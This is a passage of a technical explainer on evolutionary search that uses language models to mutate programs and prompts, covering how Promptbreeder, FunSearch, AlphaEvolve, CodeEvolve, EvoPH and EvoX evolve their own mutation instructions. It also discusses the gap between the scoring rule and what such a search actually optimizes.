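# Language-model search that evolves its own mutation instructions

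## How a language model searches by mutation and selection

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the cycle many times. For most of the method's history, the alterations were random. Genetic programming, the branch that evolves computer programs, cut and spliced pieces of code, and even a small splice often broke a working program. Since 2022, a growing number of systems have used a large language model to make the alterations. The model can read a candidate and write a changed version of it.

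The candidates in such a search are texts, most often programs or prompts. A prompt is the instruction that a language model receives before it does a task. The request that tells the model how to alter a candidate is also a text, so the same process can alter it too, and a few systems do this. Because the designer's scoring rule stays the same, this raises the question of what the search then optimizes.

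### One turn of the loop

Systems of this kind share a few parts. For program search, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists a task with an executable evaluator, a population or archive of candidates, one or more language models that write the changes, and a procedure that selects which candidates feed the next round. The evaluator is the program or test set that scores each candidate, and an archive stores past candidates. A candidate that the system picks to alter is a parent, and the altered copy is its child. The variation operator turns existing candidates into new ones, and in these systems it is a language model together with its instructions.

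The candidates can be prompts for school arithmetic, for example, scored on 100 word problems with known answers. One prompt in the population is "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral", and a model using it gets 58 problems right. The system joins this task-prompt to a mutation-prompt, an instruction for altering a candidate, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and sends both to the model. The model replies with something like "Work through the problem one step at a time, then give the answer as a number". With this new prompt the model gets 64 problems right, so the new prompt replaces a weaker member of the population and may become a parent itself. The scores and the reply are invented, but the two instructions come from *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), a system that also evolves its mutation-prompts. *Promptbreeder* writes this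 step as P′ = LLM(M + P), where P is the task-prompt, M is the mutation-prompt, which does not change in this step, and the plus sign joins two strings.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system that evolves programs. One of its test problems is packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. FunSearch evolves one short function that gives every bin a priority for the next item. The seed function returns the negative of the space that would remain in the bin, so the item goes where it leaves the least space, a rule programmers call "best fit".

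Say each bin holds 10 units, two part-filled bins have 5 and 7 units free, and items of size 4, 5 and 3 arrive in that order. Best fit puts the 4 into the first bin, leaving 1 unit free, and the 5 into the second, leaving 2. The 3 fits in neither, so it goes into a third bin. The evaluator returns the negative of the number of bins, so the score is −3. The model reads the function and writes a variant that uses the tightest bin only if the item fills it exactly, and otherwise uses the roomiest open bin. The variant puts the 4 into the second bin, leaving 3 units free, then fills the first bin with the 5 and the second with the 3. It scores −2 and enters the archive with a better chance than its parent of being chosen next time.

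Several of the functions evolved in the real search use much the same strategy, taking the tightest bin only when the fit is very close and otherwise leaving more room. On simulated instances with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, and the evolved function used 0.03% more.

### Where the idea came from

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) was the first system to put a language model in this role. It used a 300-million-parameter model trained on edits from the code-sharing site GitHub and the short messages programmers attach to them. Given a file and a message, the model predicted the edit. To mutate a program, the system drew one of three messages at random: a general notice that a function had changed (40% of the time), a notice that its parameters had changed (30%), or a request for a small change (30%).

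A repair test showed why mutation by a language model was better than random splicing. The researchers planted up to five bugs in a short function and tested whether one mutation could fix them all. With five bugs, conventional random mutation failed in all 100,000 trials, because each fix had to occur independently by chance. The language model could fix all five because it had learned from people who change several related things at once.

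Their main experiment evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots. The archive was a grid of 1,728 cells sorted by the robot's height, width and mass, and a child survived if its cell was empty or it walked further than the robot already there. The team also trained the mutation model further on edits that the archive had accepted, which greatly improved later runs. This training also changes the mutation operator, but through the model's weights rather than its instructions.

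FunSearch left the model frozen and relied on drawing many samples, about a million. Each prompt gave the model two earlier programs in ascending order of score, and the model wrote the next version. One result was a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line. It was larger than any such set known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found it. The scheme spread quickly, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applied it to open scientific problems and computing infrastructure.

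The idea of evolving the operator itself is much older than language models. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies that solve it. The system would apply some initial strategies to themselves under evolutionary pressure so that better ones could develop. Schmidhuber (2017) later described this work as genetic programming applied recursively to itself. The thesis included a small self-extending language and a few empirical results, but Schmidhuber conceded that these did not show concrete cases of self-reference and that the computers of the day were far too weak to make such cases likely.

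### Four ways to arrange the operator

Descriptions of "adaptive" or "self-improving" search can refer to quite different designs, and the differences matter for what selection can act on.

The simplest design uses a fixed mutation operator, as FunSearch does. According to Fernando and colleagues, the prompt optimizers EvoPrompt and OPRO are also examples, because they keep one hand-written mutation-prompt throughout. Each request contains different parents, but the rule for building requests stays the same. Evolution through Large Models also fits this design, because the odds of choosing each of its three messages never changed. *AdaEvolve* (2026) criticizes this rigidity, arguing that a search passes through phases that need different treatment.

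A second design gives the system a set of fixed operators and adjusts how often it uses each. This is called adaptive operator selection in evolutionary computation, and *TIDE* (2026) traces it from simple rules that follow recent rewards to bandit methods, which balance using the best-looking option against trying the others. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) added this kind of selection to EvoPrompt. The system chooses one of eleven pieces of prompt-writing advice, such as assigning the model an expert role, or chooses to apply none. An option earns a reward of 1 if the resulting prompt scores higher than every parent and 0 otherwise. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) does something similar for formula search with four operators, and keeps a minimum probability for each so that an option that failed early can be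 chosen again.

A language model can also make the choice. In *StraTune* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the record of earlier attempts and selects among three search strategies and four forms of revision each round.

It is uncertain how much the changing odds contribute. On one logic task in Ashizawa and colleagues' experiments, EvoPrompt alone scored 45.8%, the bandit version scored 78.8%, and a version that picked from the menu uniformly at random scored 71.8%, so most of the gain came from having the menu. Liu and colleagues found that random choice did worse than adaptive choice on all four of their benchmarks. In either case, the wording of the options does not change, so the search can use some operators more often but cannot produce one that the designer left out.

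In a third design, the operators form their own population. Edmonds (2001), in *Meta-Genetic Programming*, encoded operators as small program trees and bred them alongside the solutions. The method scored solutions on the problem and operators on how much they improved the solutions they acted on. Some recent language-model systems also revise the operator separately from any single candidate, though they work from a record of results. *Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Automatic Algorithm Design* (2025) feeds the performance of generated algorithms back to the model, which refines the prompts that guide mutation. It also samples from a fixed pool of strategies, so one system can mix these designs. CoCoEvolve, the system in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), goes further and changes the whole interface through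 which the model makes mutations.

Finally, a system can store an operator with the solution it acts on. Promptbreeder treats a mutation-prompt and its task-prompts as one unit of evolution and copies or overwrites them together. Edmonds describes earlier, biology-inspired work by Peter Angeline in which each program carried extra material that influenced where the next recombination would cut it. An operator stored this way can spread because the solution stored with it scores well, without needing a score of its own as it would in a separate pool.

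Which of these designs count as self-referential depends on how strictly the term is defined. Fernando and colleagues call a system self-referential if the model that alters task-prompts also alters mutation-prompts, following a further instruction called a hyper-mutation prompt. By that standard, a fixed operator and a menu do not qualify. A separate pool and an inherited operator do, provided the same process generates new operators. A stricter standard would require operators to act on themselves, with no fixed layer on top. Edmonds pointed out that a stack of operators acting on operators must end either in a fixed set or in a population that acts on itself. The tested version of Meta-Genetic Programming ended in a fixed set. Edmonds described the self-acting population as a possibility, but doubted that the same operators would suit altering both solutions and operators.

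The looser sense is the useful one for language-model systems. It marks the point at which the search can write operators that nobody supplied.

### What the score leaves open

The nominal objective is the score the designer specified for selecting candidates. For a text that guides a model, Liu and colleagues write it as J(s) = E_x[r(x, τ)], where s is the text, x is a task, τ is the model's output on that task, r is the evaluator's score, and J is the average score over tasks. The effective objective is the quantity that actually predicts which candidates survive, produce descendants and are finally returned to the user. The two can coincide, and designers usually hope they do.

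The central question is whether a search that evolves its variation operator alongside its solutions has a different effective objective from one that keeps the operator fixed, when both use the same evaluator, language model and budget.

The way a search generates candidates matters in practice because it affects which ones the search tries. The evaluator gives a candidate the same score whatever produced it, so a search that could examine every candidate would find the same best one however it generated them. But the eight-dimensional problem in FunSearch has around 3^1,600 possibilities, and the system drew about a million samples, so the result dep ​ends greatly on which candidates it happens to try.

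The system selects a candidate x as parent with probability p(x), and the model turns x into y under instructions m with probability q(y | x, m). The probability that the next candidate is y is therefore the sum of p(x) · q(y | x, m) over all parents x. The score directly affects p and whether y survives. Changing m changes what the search produces even if every score stays the same. If children also inherit m from their parents, selecting solutions also selects instructions.

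So it helps to split the effective objective into three parts and ask about each separately.

Even with a fixed operator, score alone seldom determines which candidates leave descendants. FunSearch groups programs that give identical results on every test input and picks group i with probability proportional to exp(s_i / T), where s_i is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly selection favours high scores. Within the group, it favours shorter programs, so two programs with the same score can have different chances of being picked. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this preference for shorter programs is part of why the method works. In the robot archive of Lehman and colleagues, a poor walker with an unusual shape could survive while a better walker in a crowded cell did not. An inherited operator can also make candidates' prospects differ. Suppose two task-prompts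 both score 70, but one carries a mutation-prompt that usually yields sensible revisions and the other carries one that usually yields nonsense. After a few rounds, their descendants will probably look very different.

The language model also affects which regions the search reaches, because it does not spread its proposals evenly over all possible texts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note a natural bias towards code that resembles human code, which conventional genetic programming lacks. Searches also repeat earlier work. In 121 recorded runs of four program-search systems, Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same search had deleted earlier. A rewritten instruction might weaken or strengthen such tendencies, and selection by score can only act on candidates that the model proposes.

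Finally, solutions with the same score can be good at different things. Pelleriti and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect a new algorithm, better-tuned constants, ideas the model already knew, or overfitting to the evaluator. They also rescored solutions to programming-contest problems on private tests that the search had not used. On one problem, OpenEvolve's search gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. The two systems differ in several respects besides their operators, so this contrast cannot isolate the effect of an evolving operator, but it does show that two searches can both improve the public score and return solutions that perform very differently on private tests.

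## How Promptbreeder evolves its own mutation instructions

Fernando and colleagues built Promptbreeder at Google DeepMind in 2023. Most of it is an ordinary evolutionary search for better task-prompts, but the search also rewrites the mutation-prompts it uses.

### What a unit contains and how a run begins

The population usually has 50 units of evolution, each typically holding two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model reads a question with the first task-prompt and writes some working, then reads that working with the second and writes the final answer. In the "few-shot" version, where the model also sees worked examples, a unit carries a few correct solutions to earlier questions as well. The system uses the mutation-prompt only when it makes a child.

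The user starts a run with a short description of the problem. For GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths word problems, this is the "Solve the math word problem" instruction from the earlier example. The system adds two ready-made lists. One has 56 seed mutation-prompts, from the plain ("Make a variant of the prompt") to the strange ("Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!"). The other has 39 "thinking styles", or general hints for approaching a problem, such as "Let's think step by step".

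To write a first task-prompt, the system draws one item at random from each list and places both before the problem description. It labels the description INSTRUCTION and ends the text with the label INSTRUCTION MUTANT, so that the model continues with a new version. It does this twice, once for each task-prompt, and the unit keeps a seed mutation-prompt from then on. The results vary a good deal, and for GSM8K they included "Draw a diagram representing the problem" and "Do NOT use words to write your answer".

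### One tournament

The search then repeats a short cycle:

1. The system picks two units at random.
2. It scores each unit by the share of correct answers on 100 random questions from the training set.
3. The unit with the higher score wins.
4. The system copies the winner, mutates the copy and writes it over the loser.

The winner stays in the population unchanged, so this design has parent retention. The child doesn't have to beat its parent or the unit it replaces to enter the population. It is first tested when the system draws it for a tournament.

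A batch of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate of a prompt's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 80%, the score on a random batch will typically be off by about 4 points. A rival with a true accuracy of 77% would still win about three tournaments in ten if each unit gets its own batch. Some units therefore reproduce through luck, and they pass on their mutation-prompts along with everything else.

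A generation consists of 25 such pairings. Runs generally lasted 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations, or 20 to 40 generations, and the researchers stopped them when the training score seemed to level off. They then tested the best unit from the whole run on separate questions.

### The operators

Promptbreeder picks one mutation operator at random, with equal odds, each time it makes a child. Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes, but they describe ten procedures because crossover and the shuffling of worked examples have their own probabilities.

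| Class | Operator | What goes into the child | Does the inherited mutation-prompt affect the new task-prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Zero-order | A fresh hint written from the problem description | No |
| Direct | First-order | A rewrite of the parent's task-prompt | Yes |
| Estimation of distribution | Plain list | A continuation of a list of current task-prompts | No |
| Estimation of distribution | Rank and index | A continuation of the same list, sorted by score | Yes |
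| Estimation of distribution | Lineage | A continuation of a list of the lineage's past champions | No |
| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order | A brand-new mutation-prompt and a task-prompt made with it | No |
| Hyper-mutation | First-order | A revised mutation-prompt and a task-prompt made with it | Yes, through its revision |
| Lamarckian | Working to task-prompt | A task-prompt inferred from a correct solution | No |
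| Crossover and shuffling | Prompt crossover | A task-prompt copied from another unit | No |
| Crossover and shuffling | Context shuffling | A changed set of worked examples | No |

First-order direct mutation is the step already described, P′ = LLM(M + P). The zero-order version does not use the parent prompt. It joins the problem description to the words "A list of 100 hints:" and keeps the first hint the model writes. This lets the search return to the original problem if the prompts have drifted from it.

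The estimation-of-distribution operators show the model a list of many task-prompts and have it write more. The system first removes near-duplicates, using a numerical measure of text similarity. In the plain version, the list is in random order and has no scores, because in early trials the model did not seem to understand the scores and copied entries from the list. The rank-and-index version sorts the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they run from best to worst. The researchers had noticed that the model tended to imitate the last items on a list, and they used the false label to correct for this proposal bias by hand, which appeared to make the output more varied.

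The Lamarckian operator takes its name from the theory that organisms pass on traits acquired during life. It gives the model a solution that reached the right answer and prompts it to write an instruction that could have led to that solution. This is useful when the problem description is vague or missing.

After any of these operators, there is a 10% chance that crossover replaces one of the child's task-prompts with one from another unit. Higher-scoring units are more likely to supply the replacement. Crossover never moves a mutation-prompt, so a mutation-prompt can spread only when the system copies the whole unit. In many of those copies, the mutation-prompt has had no effect on the new task-prompt.

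### Rewriting the mutation-prompt

The two hyper-mutation operators change the mutation instruction itself. Fernando and colleagues connect them to the evolution of evolvability. Evolvability is the tendency of a candidate and its operator to produce better descendants.

Zero-order hyper-mutation generates a new mutation-prompt without using the old one. The system joins the problem description to a random thinking style, and the model writes the new mutation-prompt from them. This can introduce an approach that the lineage lacked, but it also discards whatever the lineage had built up in its old mutation-prompt.

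First-order hyper-mutation revises what is already there:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

Here H is the hyper-mutation prompt, which reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". In the same step, the system then applies the new mutation-prompt M′ to the unit's task-prompt P, giving P′ = LLM(M′ + P).

Suppose that a unit has just won its tournament. Its first task-prompt is "Draw a diagram representing the problem", its second is "Generate the answer to a word problem and write it as a number", and its mutation-prompt is "How would you help an LLM to follow the instruction?" All three strings come from Fernando and colleagues' lists, though the combination and the model's replies below are invented. The system draws first-order hyper-mutation and sends the model this text:

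> Please summarize and improve the following instruction: How would you help an LLM to follow the instruction?

The model replies with "Rewrite the instruction as short, concrete steps that a language model can follow". This is M′. The system now puts it in front of the first task-prompt and sends a second request:

> Rewrite the instruction as short, concrete steps that a language model can follow. INSTRUCTION: Draw a diagram representing the problem. INSTRUCTION MUTANT:

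This time the model outputs "List the quantities in the problem, sketch how they relate, then write an equation". The child consists of this new task-prompt, the old second task-prompt and the new mutation-prompt, and it overwrites the losing unit. The parent keeps its original mutation-prompt, so both mutation-prompts are now in the population.

The second request uses the new mutation-prompt immediately because a mutation-prompt affects accuracy only through the task-prompts it rewrites. If the system stored it beside unchanged task-prompts, the next tournament would not test it. With the second request, the child's next score reflects one rewrite made with the new mutation-prompt. That score is still weak evidence, since a good mutation-prompt can produce a poor rewrite and a bad one can produce a good rewrite by chance.

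These steps are also fairly rare. Two of the nine equally likely operators are hyper-mutation, so they produce five to six children per generation. Only half of those children come from first-order hyper-mutation, which revises an inherited mutation-prompt. Over 20 to 40 generations, this would happen roughly 55 to 110 times across the whole population. Any one lineage will go through only a few of these revisions, so a mutation-prompt is unlikely to be improved many times in succession at this scale.

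### A number that evolves beside the words

Promptbreeder also evolves one numerical setting, the language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Higher temperatures give more varied text. The temperature is always zero when the model answers questions. When it writes new prompts, the temperature starts at a random value between 1.0 and 2.0, and each replication adds a random amount between −0.2 and +0.2. A unit therefore inherits a mutation instruction, which can change completely in one step, and a temperature, which changes only slightly.

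Fernando and colleagues describe the evolving temperature as one of three measures for runs that get stuck. Another adds random characters to the front of a prompt before the model rewrites it. The third is fitness sharing, a standard technique that lowers a candidate's effective score when many others resemble it. Fitness sharing alters selection directly, so an unusual prompt can beat a slightly more accurate one that has many near-copies, even though the designer's accuracy test has not changed.

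### What never evolves

Several parts of the system stay as the researchers set them. The hyper-mutation prompt never changes, and neither do the tournament, the labels around each prompt or the model's weights. Each operator remains equally likely to be drawn, however well or badly it has performed. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that the overall arrangement is also fixed. A run can change what the prompts contain, but it cannot add a third task-prompt or restrict one to certain questions.

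The hyper-mutation prompt matters most for the claim of self-reference. Tao, Wu and Wong (2026) argue in *SePO* that the self-referential loop never closes, because a person wrote this top layer and nothing in the system revises it. They are right about the structure, so Promptbreeder meets only the looser of the two standards of self-reference described earlier.

The wording of the fixed hyper-mutation prompt can also end up in the mutation-prompts it is used to modify. In one GSM8K run, the most successful mutation-prompt matched the hyper-mutation prompt almost word for word.

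The evaluator is also fixed. Fernando and colleagues note that Promptbreeder creates new ways of generating mutants but no new ways of evaluating them. The nominal objective remains accuracy on the training questions, and no mutation-prompt can change how the system marks an answer.

### The results in 2023

Fernando and colleagues tested Promptbreeder with PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. Promptbreeder's best prompts scored 83.9% on GSM8K without worked examples. The previous best prompt for the same model, which came from OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), scored 80.2%.

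Unlike Promptbreeder, OPRO uses one hand-written request for the whole run. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, fill this request with the 20 best prompts so far, their scores and three sample questions. They ask the model for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. At each step the model writes eight prompts, and the system scores them all on the same 3.5% of the GSM8K training set, about 260 questions. One run began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored about 60% on the training questions. By the sixth step, "Let's do the math!" had scored 78.2%, and the best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", appeared at step 107.

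The two teams disagree on whether a model can use scores. Fernando and colleagues left them out after their early trials, but Yang and colleagues found that showing the scores led to better prompts. Both used PaLM 2-L to write prompts, so the difference may lie in the requests. OPRO's request explains what the scores mean and includes sample questions, while Promptbreeder's bare lists do neither. If so, Promptbreeder's finding about what the model "understands" partly reflects how its requests were written.

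Promptbreeder's lead over OPRO probably did not come from a larger scoring budget. A standard 200-step OPRO run scores roughly 420,000 answers from 1,600 prompts, while a Promptbreeder run scores 100,000 to 200,000, with two model calls per answer. But among many other differences, Promptbreeder uses two prompts in sequence, draws questions from the whole training set and has several operators that don't involve mutation-prompts. So we can't tell from the 3.7-point gap how much the evolving instructions contributed.

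The winning GSM8K prompt was also odd, consisting of the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. Yang and colleagues report that, with PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. An instruction to reword a prompt faithfully can therefore still change its score a lot, and a sensible instruction to "improve" a prompt may not produce a better one.

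On ETHOS, a hate-speech classification benchmark, Promptbreeder scored 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The evolved prompts were much longer, with definitions, criteria and a warning to consider context, so some of the gain may come from added detail that a person could also have written.

The other results were mostly favourable. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Promptbreeder scored 62.2%, compared with 45.7% for the best competing prompt on the same model. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, it scored 87.8%, below the 92.2% that a hand-designed prompt had scored with an OpenAI model. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far stronger than PaLM 2-L.

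### What later prompt optimizers kept and dropped

*ReflectivePrompt* (2025), another evolutionary prompt optimizer, describes hyper-mutation as Promptbreeder's key innovation. Few later systems adopted it. The rest still used a model to rewrite a population of prompts, but focused on giving the model better information.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is a prominent example. It uses a single fixed request for all rewriting but changes the evidence included in it (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The system runs a prompt on three training questions and records the model's reasoning, any tool calls and the answers. The evaluator returns a score and a written explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of requirements the answer missed. The model reads all of this and revises the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three questions, it enters the pool, and the system scores it on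 a larger validation set. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes Promptbreeder, which evolves its mutation-prompts, from GEPA, which guides mutation by reflecting on results.

GEPA also chooses parents differently. It records which prompts score highest on each validation question. It discards any prompt that another one matches or beats on every question, then picks a parent from the rest, favouring those with the highest score on more questions.

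Suppose there are four questions. Prompt A answers the first three correctly, prompt B the last two, and prompt C the first two. B and C both average 50%, but A correctly answers every question that C does, so GEPA drops C as a possible parent. B stays because it is the only prompt that solves the fourth question, and it becomes the parent two times in five. As in FunSearch, candidates with the same score can have different chances of becoming a parent, even when the mutation operator is fixed.

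The selection rule, which determines which prompts become parents, had a large effect in a comparison on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B. GEPA's rule improved the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always choosing the best prompt as parent improved it by 6.1 points, with the rest of the search unchanged. Any study of an evolving operator needs to hold the selection rule constant, because otherwise an effect of this size may be wrongly attributed to the operator.

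Across six tasks with the same model, GEPA averaged 54.9%, up from 45.2% for the starting prompts. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, averaged 48.9% with 24,000 trial runs per task, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. GRPO did better than GEPA on one task, a set of competition maths problems. Agrawal and colleagues cite Promptbreeder but did not test against it. Their results show that a fixed instruction with rich feedback works well, but not whether evolving the instruction would improve performance further.

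A baseline named after Promptbreeder may not evolve its mutation-prompts. The "PromptBreeder" baseline in *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) picks at random from three fixed mutation instructions: make the prompt clearer, make its reasoning steps explicit, or make it more concise. Comparisons with this baseline therefore provide little evidence about evolving mutation-prompts.

Some later systems revise the operator, but separately from the solutions. In Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' *metaTextGrad* (2025), an outer loop, whose own instructions are again fixed, proposes a new prompt for the optimizer. The optimizer then runs a round of ordinary prompt optimization, and the outer loop keeps the new wording if the resulting program does better on validation questions. This gives the operator its own score, but requires an inner optimization run for every version tried. On four benchmarks the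 method averaged 53% on test questions, compared with 47% for the best existing optimizer. Part of that gain may come from a second component, which combines several optimizers into one.

SePO, by Tao and colleagues, removes the separate top layer. It uses one "prompt agent", a language model with its own instructions, to improve the prompts of other systems. During a first stage, the agent also rewrites its own instructions, so the same text serves as both the mutation prompt and the hyper-mutation prompt. SePO scores each version of these instructions by how much it improves other prompts across a pool of tasks. On five benchmarks, SePO averaged 76.4%, compared with 71.9% for a hand-written prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The evaluator and the rules of the search remain fixed, as in Promptbreeder. The agent's instructions also stop changing after the first stage, so SePO uses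 a fixed operator when it searches for a prompt for a particular task.

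## How program search systems rewrite their own search instructions

In program search, the request for a new candidate usually includes the parent program, a few other programs from the archive, their scores and some instructions about what to change. Ordinary code picks the programs and assembles the request. The search can rewrite the instructions, as Promptbreeder does, the code that assembles the request, or the whole program that does the modifying, including its instructions.

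### Guidance that evolves beside the programs

A user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, supplies an evaluator and a working program with markers around the blocks that may change. On each turn, the system draws a parent program and some others, called inspirations, from its database and builds a prompt from them. A language model then returns edits, each containing a passage from the parent and its replacement.

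Novikov and colleagues describe several ways of varying the request. Users can add background, such as equations or research papers, and write alternative phrasings for parts of the request. The system picks among these phrasings at random, using probabilities from a settings file. In "meta prompt evolution", the model itself suggests instructions and context in an extra step. The system keeps these meta-prompts in a separate database and evolves them in much the same way as the programs.

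A meta-prompt can contain advice that nobody supplied, whereas random phrasing only shuffles text that a person wrote. The separate database also lets the system use a meta-prompt with any parent, so a successful program does not automatically spread particular guidance. In Promptbreeder, guidance is stored with each candidate and spreads when that candidate succeeds. Novikov and colleagues explain the mechanism in one sentence and do not say how the system decides which meta-prompts to keep. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up computation on encrypted data, mentions a code database and a pool of prompts but gives no more detail.

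Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, the service varies its core instructions from one generation to the next to keep the model from repeating the same coding patterns. This happens internally, and users cannot configure it. It could be meta-prompt evolution, a rotation of phrasings written by Google staff, or a mixture. The documentation does not mention keeping instructions that work well. Users can also have their evaluator return written comments on each program, which the service adds to later requests, much as GEPA does.

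Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists the settings a user can control, including a problem description of up to 5,000 characters, background material and one or two language models. When there are several measures of quality, the user can also set how often the system draws parents from the programs that no other program beats overall. No setting controls the changing instructions, so an outside researcher can hold the language model constant but not the wording of the requests. This makes the service poorly suited to testing the effect of evolving instructions.

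AlphaEvolve can also evolve search methods in a different sense. For many mathematical problems, the candidate program is itself a search procedure. The evaluator gives it the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. Novikov and colleagues report that the final constructions often came from a sequence of such procedures. Early ones were good at making large gains from a crude start, and later ones were good at fine-tuning. These programs are solutions, not variation operators, because they search for point sets or packings and have no influence on how AlphaEvolve writes its next program. But they show that a procedure that would have done well early in a run may achieve nothing later, because the starting point has changed. The same difficulty arises when a search evolves its own strategy.

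*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes in much more detail how prompts and programs can evolve together. The open-source system divides its search into islands, which evolve separately but occasionally exchange their best members. Each island has one population of programs and another of prompts, and the system records which prompt produced each program.

At each step, CodeEvolve either refines a good program or tries something new. To refine, it picks a parent program with probability proportional to 1 divided by the program's rank, then gives the model that program, the prompt that produced it, several of its ancestors and a few inspirations. On an island with four programs, the best program and its prompt are used in 48% of refinements, and the worst program and its prompt in 12%. CodeEvolve also gives each prompt a fitness equal to the best score among the programs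 that prompt has produced.

To try something new, CodeEvolve draws a program S and a prompt P independently and uniformly at random, so S need not be a program that P produced. It then makes two calls:

P′ = A(P, S)

S′ = L(P′, S, I)

Here A is an auxiliary model that reads the old prompt and the program, then writes a richer prompt, L is the model that writes programs, and I is the set of inspirations. The system omits the program's ancestors at this step so that the model can depart from them.

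As an invented example, suppose the task is to pack circles into a square. The old prompt only states the problem, and the program places the circles on a regular grid. The auxiliary model might write a new prompt that adds: "A regular grid wastes space along the edges. Treat all the positions and radii as variables and improve them together with a numerical optimizer." The second call would then rewrite the grid program using this advice. Like first-order hyper-mutation in Promptbreeder, CodeEvolve uses the new instruction immediately. But Promptbreeder's model receives only the old instruction when it writes a new one, while CodeEvolve's auxiliary model also receives a program, so it can give advice about that program's particular weaknesses.

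In most of the experiments, CodeEvolve rewrites its prompts mainly when the existing ones have stopped producing better programs. It tracks the best score over a recent window and raises the probability of exploration when the score stops improving, which makes new prompts more likely. Once progress resumes, the probability gradually returns to its usual level. The researchers set this rule in advance, and no step in the loop rewrites the instructions given to the auxiliary model.

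EvoPH bases its guidance on the latest result. It evolves heuristics (quick rules that give good but not always optimal answers) for bin packing and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). The system first appeared in *Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Automatic Algorithm Design*, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) later published it as *Experience-Driven Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Autonomous Algorithm Design*.

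EvoPH updates the guidance by giving the language model the current prompt, the measurements for a parent program and its child, and the history of the exchange, along with a fixed instruction for writing a better prompt. Under this instruction, the model should identify the fault in the old prompt if the child did worse. The new prompt should request improvements if the child ran and repairs if it crashed. The opening description of the model's role has to stay the same.

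In one example, the starting prompt asked for the best balance between solution quality and speed, but the evolved version put working code above everything else. When a program had failed, the prompt told the model to focus only on the error by reading the error messages, checking for mistakes at the ends of arrays and testing the fix on small inputs. For a working program, it suggested trying different ways of searching among neighbouring routes.

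The evolved prompt separates repairing broken code from improving working code, but that division was already in the fixed instruction, so it did not really emerge from the search. Similarly, one of Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts repeated the hyper-mutation prompt. The specific advice about arrays and error messages is more likely to be something the system learned from its own failures.

The example also shows that guidance can include a goal different from the evaluator's. EvoPH's evaluator always measures how far each answer is from the optimum, but after a crash, the evolved prompt includes an instruction to forget about optimization and produce valid code. The model writes its proposals to meet that goal, so a rewritten prompt can change what the model is trying to achieve for several steps while the nominal objective stays the same. In this case the two goals agree in the long run,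 since a program that crashes cannot score well, but nothing in the design guarantees that they always will.

Each request also includes an instruction chosen from EvoPH's fixed pool, based on the record of earlier results. The pool covers five kinds of change: adjusting constants, removing redundant calculations, reorganizing the code, rewriting one central rule, or starting again from scratch.

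### A search strategy written as code

In all these systems, code written by the designers still chooses which programs go into the request. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, let the language model rewrite that code during the run. They define a search strategy S as a rule that looks at all the programs evaluated so far, the database D, and returns three things:

C_S(D) → (x_par, π, I)

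Each request contains a parent program x_par, an operator π that specifies what kind of change to make, and an optional set of inspirations I. The strategy is implemented as a Python class with two functions, one that adds newly evaluated programs to the population and one that chooses the contents of the next request. The model may change how both functions work internally, but it must not alter the programs' scores.

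The search uses three operators. Local refinement is for small edits, such as tuning a parameter. Structural variation is for larger redesigns, such as switching to a different type of algorithm. Free-form variation allows any change. A small language model writes the text for these operators once, at the start of each problem, from the problem description. After that, the strategy refers to the operators by fixed labels, and evolution can change when the search uses each operator, but not the operator's wording.

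EvoX therefore falls between two of the designs described earlier. It chooses its operator wording from a menu, as the bandit systems do, but the model can write selection rules that the designers never thought of. A new rule can also change the request a great deal without changing the operator text. "Redesign this program" may lead to one result when the examples are ten near-copies of the parent, and to another when they include a program that is strong where the parent is weak.

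The system has two loops. The inner loop produces programs with the current strategy, and the outer loop decides whether to replace that strategy. One pass goes like this:

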